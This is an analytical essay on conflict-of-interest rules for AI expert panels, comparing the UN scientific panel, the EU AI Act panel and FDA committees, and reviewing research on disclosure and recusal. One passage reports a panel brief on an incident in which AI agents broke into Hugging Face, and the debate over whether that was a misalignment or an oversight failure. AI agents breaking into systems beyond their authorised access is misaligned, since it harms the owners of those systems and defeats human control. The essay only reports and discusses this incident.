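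Knowing a member's employer does not tell readers how to interpret what the member says. On September 21, 2026, Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful" when a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone. Her remark could reflect her employer's interests, or she may simply have been giving her scientific opinion. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported similar comments at the same event from the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, neither of whom works for a lab. Disclosing Barral's employer at least lets readers judge her remark for themselves.

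A government can also be the source of a conflict of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine abstained in the appointment vote and raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The article did not name the expert or describe the conflict. The resolution's phrase "professional and personal interests" is broad enough to cover loyalty to a government, but a disclosure form seems unlikely to reveal such loyalty.

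### Who checks the declarations

By one account, the UN did more checking than the resolution required. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reported that UN officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. Kahl presented this as an example of good practice.

Screening before appointment is sensible because passing over one of 2,600 candidates is much easier than removing a member later. But in 2025 the members had not yet chosen what they would write about in 2026, so a recusal agreed at the start would have had to anticipate those topics. FDA staff, by contrast, screen people again before each meeting.

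The reviewers also had a stake in the result. The UN's digital technologies office helped review the candidates and now coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN says the secretariat provides support on request and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Oweke wrote that governments had been unwilling to let this office run the secretariat and had wanted to draw on several UN agencies. The IPCC has a similar weakness, since the scientists who review its authors' forms also help choose the authors.

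Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations. That may well be true, but nobody outside the UN can check, because it has not published what members declared or which remedies it agreed with them.

### The criticism of July 2026

The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized it for containing no declarations of individual members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The report did name the panel's funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and it did not separate money from in-kind support.

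They added that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but argued that trust has to be earned through transparency, as climate scientists had found. They compared three international bodies. The European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The AI panel had neither published its declarations nor set up such a committee.

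The missing amounts matter most for the private donor. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that eBay's founder set up, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quotes a notice of the purchase from the Guardian, which has also received Omidyar money. A panel that assesses the dangers of AI models therefore has a funder with a stake in a company that makes them. This tie would deserve more attention if its contribution paid for the staff who draft the reports than if it paid for a few plane tickets. The resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and publishing a donor's name without the amount seems a minimal way to comply.

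Tucker and colleagues also objected to the report's emphasis. They thought it gave much more space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. In the terms of this reference, the complaint is about bias, and the remedy would be a balance of views. The resolution tells the UN to balance the panel by geography, gender and discipline, but does not mention points of view. A panel could meet all three requirements and still consist mostly of people who agree about which risks matter.

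The critics wanted the panel to publish full declarations, form a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pay attention to balance in its author teams. They also asked for pooled funding, so that no single donor's money would go to a particular report. Publication would probably be the easiest of these, because the declarations already exist. But the members wrote them for the UN, and some might object to having their spouse's investments posted online. The UN could instead publish summaries that give the company's name and the type of interest but not its value.

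The article ends with its own two-sentence disclosure that Virginia Dignum had been a member of the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support her group. This gives readers most of what they need to judge the authors' position.

### The Byline Times report

Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (September 25, 2026) that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation by Byline Times, a British publication. Byline Times described the AI panel as having close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

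"Financed" could mean a grant, like Open Philanthropy's to OpenAI, or an investment, like Moskovitz's in Anthropic. A panel member whose donor owns no shares in a lab has a much smaller conflict than one whose donor does, and even a donor's shares tie the member to the lab only indirectly.

The UN's acknowledgment that members have conflicts of interest is not very damning, because it requires them to disclose conflicts and it appointed people who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It matters more whether any member stepped aside from any work as a result. When a newspaper accused Rajendra Pachauri of conflicts of interest in 2009, the IPCC had no policy on them. In 2026 the UN had a rule and members' declarations, but it had published nothing it could use to answer newspaper criticism.

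### A brief about one company

The panel's first thematic brief, dated September 21, 2026, examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A survey of a whole field, like the annual report, rarely affects one company, but this brief could directly affect OpenAI's reputation and perhaps its legal position. Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Members who work for those companies had a much clearer interest in the brief than in a chapter on schools or farming.

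Thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The IPCC can tolerate authors with interests partly because many outside experts review each draft. A brief written within two months of an incident doesn't get that much review, so it seems to need stricter recusal rules than the annual report.

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that it treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight and security engineering, and that this shifted blame from the company to its software. They preferred to rely on ordinary legal liability. They also listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four concerns.

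If they are right about the brief, its approach would suit any company that builds AI agents, including the employers of several members. But passages they quote from the brief attribute the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discuss how civil liability and insurance might make companies more careful. Many researchers without company ties, including Bengio, also think that loss of control is the main danger. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an interest or a belief shaped the brief. The panel could make this easier to judge by naming the people who drafted each brief and anyone who stayed out of the drafting.

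### The Oxford proposal

In May 2025, before governments had agreed on the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter structure. The core expert committee would consist of scientists, scholars and technical experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government". Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have a separate advisory council.

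Under the proposal, the core committee would draft the annual report. A working group's reports would start as public drafts and become final only after consultation with that committee. Industry members could therefore contribute what they knew about the newest models, while people without industry ties would make the final judgments on the science. The United Nations University (2025) later similarly recommended that scientific panels use private-sector insight in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

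Governments did not adopt the proposal's division between a core committee and working groups with outside experts. Their limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit the industry's total share, so 20 companies could have supplied all 40 members.

The Oxford rule would be difficult to apply strictly. It would exclude employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, but a professor who co-founded a small AI company would also seem to have a direct tie. If the UN had counted such founders too, it would have had to replace about ten members. Some of them come from countries with few other AI specialists, and the resolution requires geographic balance. "Direct ties to government" is even harder to define, because many members work at public universities. A narrower rule would get most of the benefit if it kept current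 employees of AI developers off the core committee but let company founders sit if they published their interests.

The rules of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could change soon. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review during the session that begins that autumn.

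### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI products, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission set the panel's rules in an implementing regulation in March 2025. The panel supports the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the law's rules on general-purpose models, and can warn the office that a particular model may be dangerous. A warning could lead to an investigation of a specific lab, so the panel's work resembles an FDA committee's more than the IPCC's.

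Article 68 of the Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each member must write a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage and prevent conflicts.

| Question | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lab employee be a member? | Yes, up to two from each company | No |
| What must members declare? | Conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterward | Their interests |
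| Can the public read the declarations? | The resolution does not require it | Yes, by law |
| Who reviews them? | UN officials, before nomination | The European AI Office |
| What follows from a conflict? | Recusal or another remedy where necessary, according to Kahl | Whatever the AI Office's procedures provide |

The EU's independence rule is clear for lab employees but surprisingly broad for everyone else. Under the Act, a provider is roughly anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A hospital that built its own diagnostic tool might qualify, as might a university department that released one. If the AI Office applied the rule literally, it would lose many experts with no connection to the labs. It would make more sense for the Office to ask whether the provider's products are the kind the panel assesses.

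Article 68 also doesn't specify how long a former lab employee must wait before counting as independent. But because the experts' declarations are public, a researcher or journalist who thinks the AI Office has been too lenient can point to the relevant entry.

### The four advisers in New York and Brussels

The shareholder could join the UN panel, and the resolution would not require them to sell. They would have to declare their shares in the lab if they saw a conflict, and the UN might ask them to stay out of a brief about that lab, but the public would not know about the declaration or the recusal. The shares would be hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that panel members be independent of providers. If the AI Office accepted the shares anyway, the public could read about them.

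A former employee who left a lab six months ago would face no formal obstacle to joining the UN panel. The EU would have to decide whether the person was independent of a provider that had employed them so recently. An obvious solution would be to accept the person but exclude them from work on warnings about their old employer, much as the American one-year rule would.

The grantee's position is similar at the UN and in the EU. The grantee's institute is not an AI provider, and a donor's shares in a lab are not the grantee's own. The UN's reference to professional interests could cover dependence on a donor, but a grantee who had never thought of that dependence as a conflict would probably not declare it. The EU's required public declaration would help only if the form covered funders.

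Neither panel would have a reason to exclude the campaigner, because the EU's test concerns ties to providers, not opinions, and the UN selects people for expertise. The same is true of an opponent of strict rules who has no job at a lab. But neither the resolution nor Article 68 requires the panel to include both.

### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its summit in November 2023 and chose Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. An Expert Advisory Panel advises the chair on the report's content, under principles and procedures that the government has published alongside its *International AI Safety Report* notice. The panel's members are nominees of the UN, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the 30 nations invited to the summit. The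 government lists each member's country and post. Canada, for example, nominated its chief science advisor.

These advisers resemble representative members, since readers know which government chose each of them. This arrangement is reasonable for a panel that comments on drafts, but the list does not cover private interests, and a government's nominee could own shares in an AI lab.

The chair has much more influence. According to Kahl, Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The government justified this partly by his "unique relationship" with Mila as the report's chair. The practical reason was that the report needed staff who answered to him, and Mila could employ them.

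British procurement law required an assessment of conflicts of interest before the contract award, and officials prepared one. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish it or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. The secrecy is odd, even if the contract was a good decision, because the assessment presumably explains why the arrangement was acceptable.

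Besides co-chairing the UN panel, Bengio sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. In July 2025 he also joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a UK AISI program that funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. The program had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy by February 2026. Bengio leads one of the 60 projects it funds, at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months goes to LawZero, not to him personally, and pays for staff and overheads.

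In another Lords question, in October 2026, a peer asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusals had applied in the first round. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This is a strong reply to the suggestion that Bengio helped choose his own project, but it doesn't address the declarations or recusals. Kahl pointed out that an adviser with no part in choosing grants might still have shaped the program's priorities beforehand, and that the government had not said whether the board did. The first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, which doesn't settle the question.

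Kahl stressed that his questions were for the institutions and that he was not accusing Bengio of anything. He mainly argued that each body checks its own decision and may assume that somebody else has checked the rest. The UK looked at a contract and a grant, and the UN looked at a nomination. A body that appoints an expert in high demand could ask for a full list of their other advisory roles and funders, and briefly explain how it dealt with any overlap. Few people have Bengio's standing, so this would add little work.

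The EU panel has a more specific reason to ask about LawZero, which might count as a provider under the AI Act if it released a model in Europe, even for free. Bengio might then no longer be independent of AI providers.

### Company heads as advisers

Some panels appoint people because of the companies they run. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and elected officials. The executives served openly as heads of their companies, so readers of the board's advice would know they were not disinterested scientists. The department wanted to learn what the companies could do and get them to agree to do it.

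That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers and others. One might expect a board with so many companies on it to favor voluntary measures, but the department had little power to impose duties on the labs anyway.

The UN has created a body of the same kind alongside its scientific panel. In July 2026 Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the International Telecommunication Union was convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and its members include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive. Benioff can speak for Salesforce on the commission, while the company's chief scientist, Savarese, is supposed to set its interests aside when he serves on the scientific panel.

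The president's science council, which David Sacks joined in 2026, is harder to classify because its name suggests independent scientific advice but its members include the heads of technology companies. If the members serve as special government employees, section 208 applies to them, but only when they work on a "particular matter", and much of a science council's work is too broad to count as one. A national plan for research funding probably would not count, even if it paid for many chips from one member's company, but advice on export controls that affected only a few chip makers probably would.

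A chief executive who recommends that the government buy more computing power has the same interest on either body. Readers would have automatically discounted that advice from the homeland security board, but to discount it from a council with an academic-sounding name, they have to know who the members are and what they own. The White House could solve most of this problem by appointing company heads as representative members and keeping the independent seats for people who could accept those seats' conflict-of-interest rules.

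## Do conflict-of-interest rules improve advice, and what do they cost?

Conflict-of-interest rules keep some well-qualified people off government panels, so it matters whether they improve the advice. Most of the evidence comes from the FDA, whose committees vote in public after an official reads out the members' declared conflicts. Nobody seems to have compared similar committees with and without such rules. Researchers have instead studied whether members with a financial tie vote differently from colleagues without one, and psychologists have tested experimentally whether disclosure protects the people who receive advice.

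### How members with conflicts vote

In 2005 an FDA panel reviewed the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the members with ties, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

People remember that meeting because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to the usual case. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers every meeting of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the 221 meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

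The study compared the votes of members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, so that everyone was judging the same drug. This design is sensible, but it excludes meetings where the vote was unanimous or nobody had a conflict, which left only 23 of the 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote. At those 23 meetings, members with any relevant tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. For example, if 60 out of 100 members without ties supported a drug, about 66 out of 100 with ties would.

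Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, although a competitor would usually prefer that it failed. Members with ties to the sponsor were less likely to support it, but that estimate came from 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the people with the most serious sponsor ties, or that a tie to any drug company might indicate sympathy with the industry in general.

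They also calculated what would have happened if nobody with a conflict had voted. The margin would have moved against the drug at 31 meetings and toward it at eight, but no result would have changed. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because many of the votes were unanimous. If a committee supports a drug by ten votes to none, removing three of those votes cuts the margin to seven.

FDA supporters praised the study as proof that the agency's rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The FDA argued that the results counted against the charge that money taints votes, because a vote for a competitor's drug is a vote against one's own interest. It then paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to extend the analysis to medical devices and biological products and to meetings up to early 2008. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and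 Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) used Public Citizen's data as well as its own and found no evidence that members with a financial interest tended to vote for that interest.

A larger study found different results. Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. Its odds ratios compare a member's odds of voting favorably with those of a member who has no ties. The last column below converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that 60% of members without ties support a drug.

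| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share who would support the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | About 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | About 69% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | About 88% |

The result for members with ties to several companies is compatible with either no bias or a modest one, and the gap between 1.16 and 1.49 may be partly due to chance. The result for advisory boards is much harder to dismiss, and it fits the National Academies' view that a long, close relationship with a company is a more serious conflict than an occasional fee.

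### What the votes leave open

A drug company chooses its own advisory board, and it will tend to choose doctors who already think well of its product. Some of the 88% might have voted for the drug without receiving a dollar. The vote studies cannot separate this selection from the effect of the money, because nobody assigns company ties at random. An agency may not need to know which one explains the votes, since a panel full of people the sponsor picked for their enthusiasm would be unbalanced either way. But if the company selected people who already agreed with it, making them give up the advisory job before the meeting would not change their votes.

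The studies also covered committees that already had rules. If FDA staff had removed everyone with a very large interest, the remaining members might have shown little bias because the rules worked. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, since the data would also be consistent with the rules being unnecessary.

Both studies also relied on members' self-reported ties, so they could easily have counted a patient representative whose group takes drug-company money as having no conflict.

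None of this measures whether the advice was right. A vote for a good drug is better advice than a vote against it, whether or not the member has a tie to the sponsor. A direct test would follow the drugs for years and check whether members with or without ties had voted better, though doctors might still disagree about which drugs had been worth approving.

A small bias among advisers can still matter if the agency shares it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* examined decisions on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side favoring approval. A committee that leans toward sponsors would therefore remove a check on approvals, which the FDA seems to need more than a check on rejections.

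The result about members with several ties is the most useful one for AI and the easiest to misread, because ties to competing companies balance each other only when the companies' interests conflict. Someone who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has little reason to favor one of them when a panel reviews a particular model. But if the panel is deciding whether every lab must undergo testing, all three clients may want the same answer.

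### Payments that arrive after the meeting

The FDA's disclosure form covers current interests and some work from the past year, so it cannot show who will hire an adviser later. Piller's investigation for the journal *Science*, *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), covered 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that it approved between 2008 and 2014. A majority later received travel money, consulting fees or research subsidies from the makers of those drugs or from competing firms.

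The investigation was possible because a 2010 law makes drug and device companies report even very small payments to doctors, and the government publishes the records. The analysis used records from 2013 to 2016 (Medical Xpress, 2018), so it would have missed any payments that advisers on the earliest drugs received in the first few years.

The figures do not show that advisers were "getting rewarded later" by companies they had helped, as Axios (2018) described it. They include payments from competitors, who had no obvious reason to reward a vote for someone else's drug, and the FDA had approved all 28 drugs. Leading specialists also get consulting offers whether or not they have served on a committee. To test whether companies reward favorable votes, researchers would need to compare the later income of members who voted for a drug with that of members who voted against it, and preferably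 with that of similar doctors who never served.

Even so, an adviser who has seen colleagues receive such offers may reasonably expect one. Section 208 covers negotiations and arrangements about a future job, but not the mere expectation of an offer. A rule against accepting money from an affected company for a year after a meeting would address this more directly than any disclosure form, although some doctors would decline to serve on those terms.

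The same problem seems worse in AI, because there are fewer companies and the offers can be much larger. A panel member who recommends light testing in March could be a lab's paid consultant by September. The British rules on outside appointments might apply to a civil servant who did this, but they do not seem to cover a professor who sat on a panel for ten days. No public database of lab payments to outside experts seems to exist, so a journalist could not repeat the Science investigation for AI.

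### When disclosure makes advice worse

Governments often respond to a conflict of interest by making the adviser disclose it. Disclosure is cheap and lets advisers keep their jobs and shares, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can backfire.

"The Dirt on Coming Clean" (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which one participant estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Another participant, who had better information about the jar, gave advice. Some of these advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this conflict of interest, their advice became more biased, and the people they advised did not discount it as much as they should have.

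The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also have expected the listener to discount the advice, and so raised their figure to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in further experiments. A later replication with estimates of house prices again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, but it found little effect on the listeners' own estimates.

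Listeners have trouble discounting a conflicted adviser's estimate because people are bad at ignoring a number once they have heard it. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses, although they were obviously irrelevant. An official who hears a lab shareholder put the risk of some accident at one in a thousand may remember the figure long after forgetting the disclosure.

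Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several other experiments with more encouraging results. In one, disclosure reduced bias when listeners could see how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation. Disclosure also helped in a second experiment when listeners could punish bad advice, and in a third when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first.

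Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In some of them, the adviser knew the range that contained the true value and gave a figure outside it. Real advisers usually work with uncertain evidence and believe what they say, so there is no clear lie to detect or punish. This seems right for medicine and even more so for AI, where experts honestly disagree about almost every important risk. But Cain was defending his own earlier experiments. He and Banker declared no conflicts of interest, which is true in the usual sense because that sense doesn't cover a researcher's stake in his earlier work.

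Disclosure may do more good by changing what advisers own. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* found that a duty to disclose can be beneficial when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. This supports telling recruits, before they join a panel, that the public will see any lab shares they keep, since some would presumably sell. It would not help with a grantee whose salary depends on one donor, or anyone else who can't easily get rid of the interest.

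*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but followed the advice more often. In one, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket that was worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did. Passengers didn't want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was dishonest.

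In another of these experiments, 84% of people followed conflicted advice when the adviser personally disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when they learned of it from a third party. In a separate test, giving people a chance to change their minds after the adviser had left reduced compliance from 88% to 50%.

These were mostly one-time encounters between strangers with little money at stake, whereas members of an expert panel know the subject and can argue with each other. Still, the results suggest some easy improvements. An official should announce a member's interest, as the FDA does for waivers, because a member who announces it personally may make colleagues reluctant to object. Holden Karnofsky's habit of opening meetings by mentioning his wife's Anthropic shares was honest, but it may have had this effect on the other people present. It also seems better for members with conflicts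 to leave the room before the discussion ends, whereas the nuclear safety committee lets them stay.

There is much less evidence on recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods than on disclosure. Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure and for research on how institutions put their policies into practice.

### Can agencies find enough experts without conflicts?

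The usual argument against strict rules is that companies also want to hire the best experts. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma. In GAO's 2008 audit of the FDA's committees, agency staff and former members generally agreed that the FDA and the industry wanted the same leading experts. FDA officials also considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit, although it could produce only a limited number of names. An agency that relies on its advisers to suggest new ones will probably find many people with the same ties.

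Strict rules can leave a committee without expertise it needs. When an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest.

*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study the FDA paid Eastern Research Group to do, scored the expertise of 124 members from 0 to 1, based on their years of experience, their publications and how often other scientists cited them. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31. Among the members with waivers, those with more money at stake were no more expert than those with less.

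The firm then tried to replace 17 members who had received waivers. In about 88 hours of searching, it found 70 people with similar specialties, whose average score was 0.54. FDA staff checked their published articles for financial disclosures:

| What the articles showed | 17 members with waivers | 70 possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| A financial tie to a drug company | 11 | 32 |
| Indirect support, such as a company grant | 2 | 5 |
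| A statement that the author had no conflict | 3 | 30 |
| No information | 1 | 3 |

The 30 people who reported no conflict could in theory have replaced the members in every specialty except pharmacology. But the articles were an unreliable guide to conflicts. All 17 members in the left-hand column needed waivers, yet three of them had stated that they had no conflict. The study concluded that many of the replacements would need waivers too, that recruiting would cost much more and take longer, and that the prospect of a committee without conflicts was "speculative". None of the 70 people were contacted for the study, and some would surely have refused.

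Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the data. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) describes a letter in which several public interest groups told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007) reports a similar argument from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which also disputed the claim that members with waivers had greater expertise.

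A rough calculation from the study's figures partly supports the critics. If the replacements' articles concealed conflicts as often as the members' articles did, about eight or nine of the 30 had an undeclared conflict, which would leave around 21 people for 17 seats. Some of the other 40 might also have been acceptable, since a past tie to one drug company would not matter at a meeting about another company's product. The margin is thin and would vanish if half of them declined. But the firm found the 70 names in little more than two working weeks, so it had not exhausted the supply of candidates.

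Lurie and colleagues found that on seven of the FDA's 16 drug committees, members had conflicts in 20% or fewer of their appearances, compared with 51% on the committee on anesthetics. A shortage of experts without conflicts in one specialty is therefore a reason for waivers in that specialty, but it doesn't justify lenient rules everywhere.

### Is the AI pool too small for strict rules?

Much AI expertise is in companies. Stanford University's AI Index reports that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% in 2023, and that 71% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went to work in industry, up from 41% in 2011.

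These figures cover where people build models and where new graduates go, not how many people could advise a government. The pool of experts outside the labs may well be tiny for a question such as how a lab's training methods might hide a dangerous ability. But a panel on mandatory testing also needs people who understand statistics, computer security, biological weapons and the regulation of other risky industries, many of whom have never worked for a lab. The panel could hear from lab employees as witnesses on training methods and reserve its votes for members without ties to the labs.

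Recruitment so far does not suggest a general shortage of candidates. The UN's scientific panel on AI had about 65 applicants for each seat. Many may have been unqualified, but the UN evidently still had other candidates when it appointed technology-company employees. UK AISI has hired people away from labs. In the United States, politics may have hindered recruitment more than any ethics rule has, since CAISI lost Collin Burns after four days.

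How much expertise a panel loses under a strict rule depends on whom the rule excludes. With a ban on current lab employees, a panel would probably lose little, because they can still testify. A ban on shareholders would exclude many former employees, who are often the most useful advisers. The estimated holdings of Anthropic's employees average about $44 million each, although early employees presumably hold far more than most. Some of them might still accept a forced sale at a fair price. A ban that also covered everyone whose research depends on a donor with lab shares could exclude much of the independent AI safety field, leaving mostly people who had never worked on the problem full time.

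Nobody seems to have studied whether AI panels could be filled with experts who have no conflicts, as Eastern Research Group did for the FDA in 2007. A government could list the skills a panel needs, search for people who have them, and ask about their shares, employers and funders. It could also ask whether they were willing to serve, which the 2007 study did not. If the search found two or three candidates without conflicts for each seat, a shortage of experts would not justify waivers for that panel. If it found none for a seat, the government would have a good reason for a waiver and could publish the search as evidence.

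### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Officials can also use accusations of conflicted advice to remove advisers they do not want. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines, accusing the committee of persistent conflicts of interest.

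That August, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA that the share of committee members declaring conflicts had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. The true figure may have been higher if some members did not declare theirs, but that would be a reason to investigate those members.

Recusal and divestment address the conflicts of individual members. Dismissing the whole committee treats every member as conflicted and gives those without conflicts no way to clear themselves. If Kennedy's real objection was that the members were too favorable to vaccines, he was describing a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy would have been to add people with other views.

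The committee's record is also relevant to the argument that conflict rules cause a shortage of advisers. Vaccines, like AI, are a specialized field with a few large companies, yet conflicts became rare and the committee still had 17 members, though the change took about two decades.

Federal health officials have used conflicts in a similar way to defend holding fewer FDA meetings, although waivers had long been rare. An official could use the same tactic to remove almost any AI adviser, because nearly all of them have worked for a lab, taken a grant from a donor who owns lab shares, or publicly criticized the industry. Written rules make this harder if they specify in advance which interests disqualify someone and require officials to publish their reasons.

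### Auditors whom the labs pay

A government may ask outside firms to audit AI labs instead of relying on a panel. The auditor then has a conflict that few advisers have, because the company under review is also its customer. Accounting has long had this problem. According to Cain's dissertation, the auditors had conflicts of interest in each of a series of corporate scandals in the early 2000s, including Enron and WorldCom. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients, so an auditor who upset a client could lose both contracts.

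That year American regulators began requiring audit firms to disclose what a client paid them and for which services. In principle, an investor could use that information to decide to trust an audit less. Trusting a report less is not much use when it covers whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the public needs to know whether the finding is correct.

After the accounting scandals, Congress went well beyond requiring disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made them rotate the partners in charge, and set a cooling-off period for auditors who move to senior financial jobs at a client. A rule on the independence of AI auditors could copy all three measures and also limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one lab. These limits would be a heavy burden in a field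 with few qualified evaluators, some of which might get most of their work from two or three labs.

Who chooses the auditor matters as much as the fee. If a lab can replace an auditor who reports bad news, even an auditor with no shares and no consulting business has a reason to soften its findings. A public body could instead collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors itself. The auditors would then depend on the public body for work, and on whoever controlled its budget.
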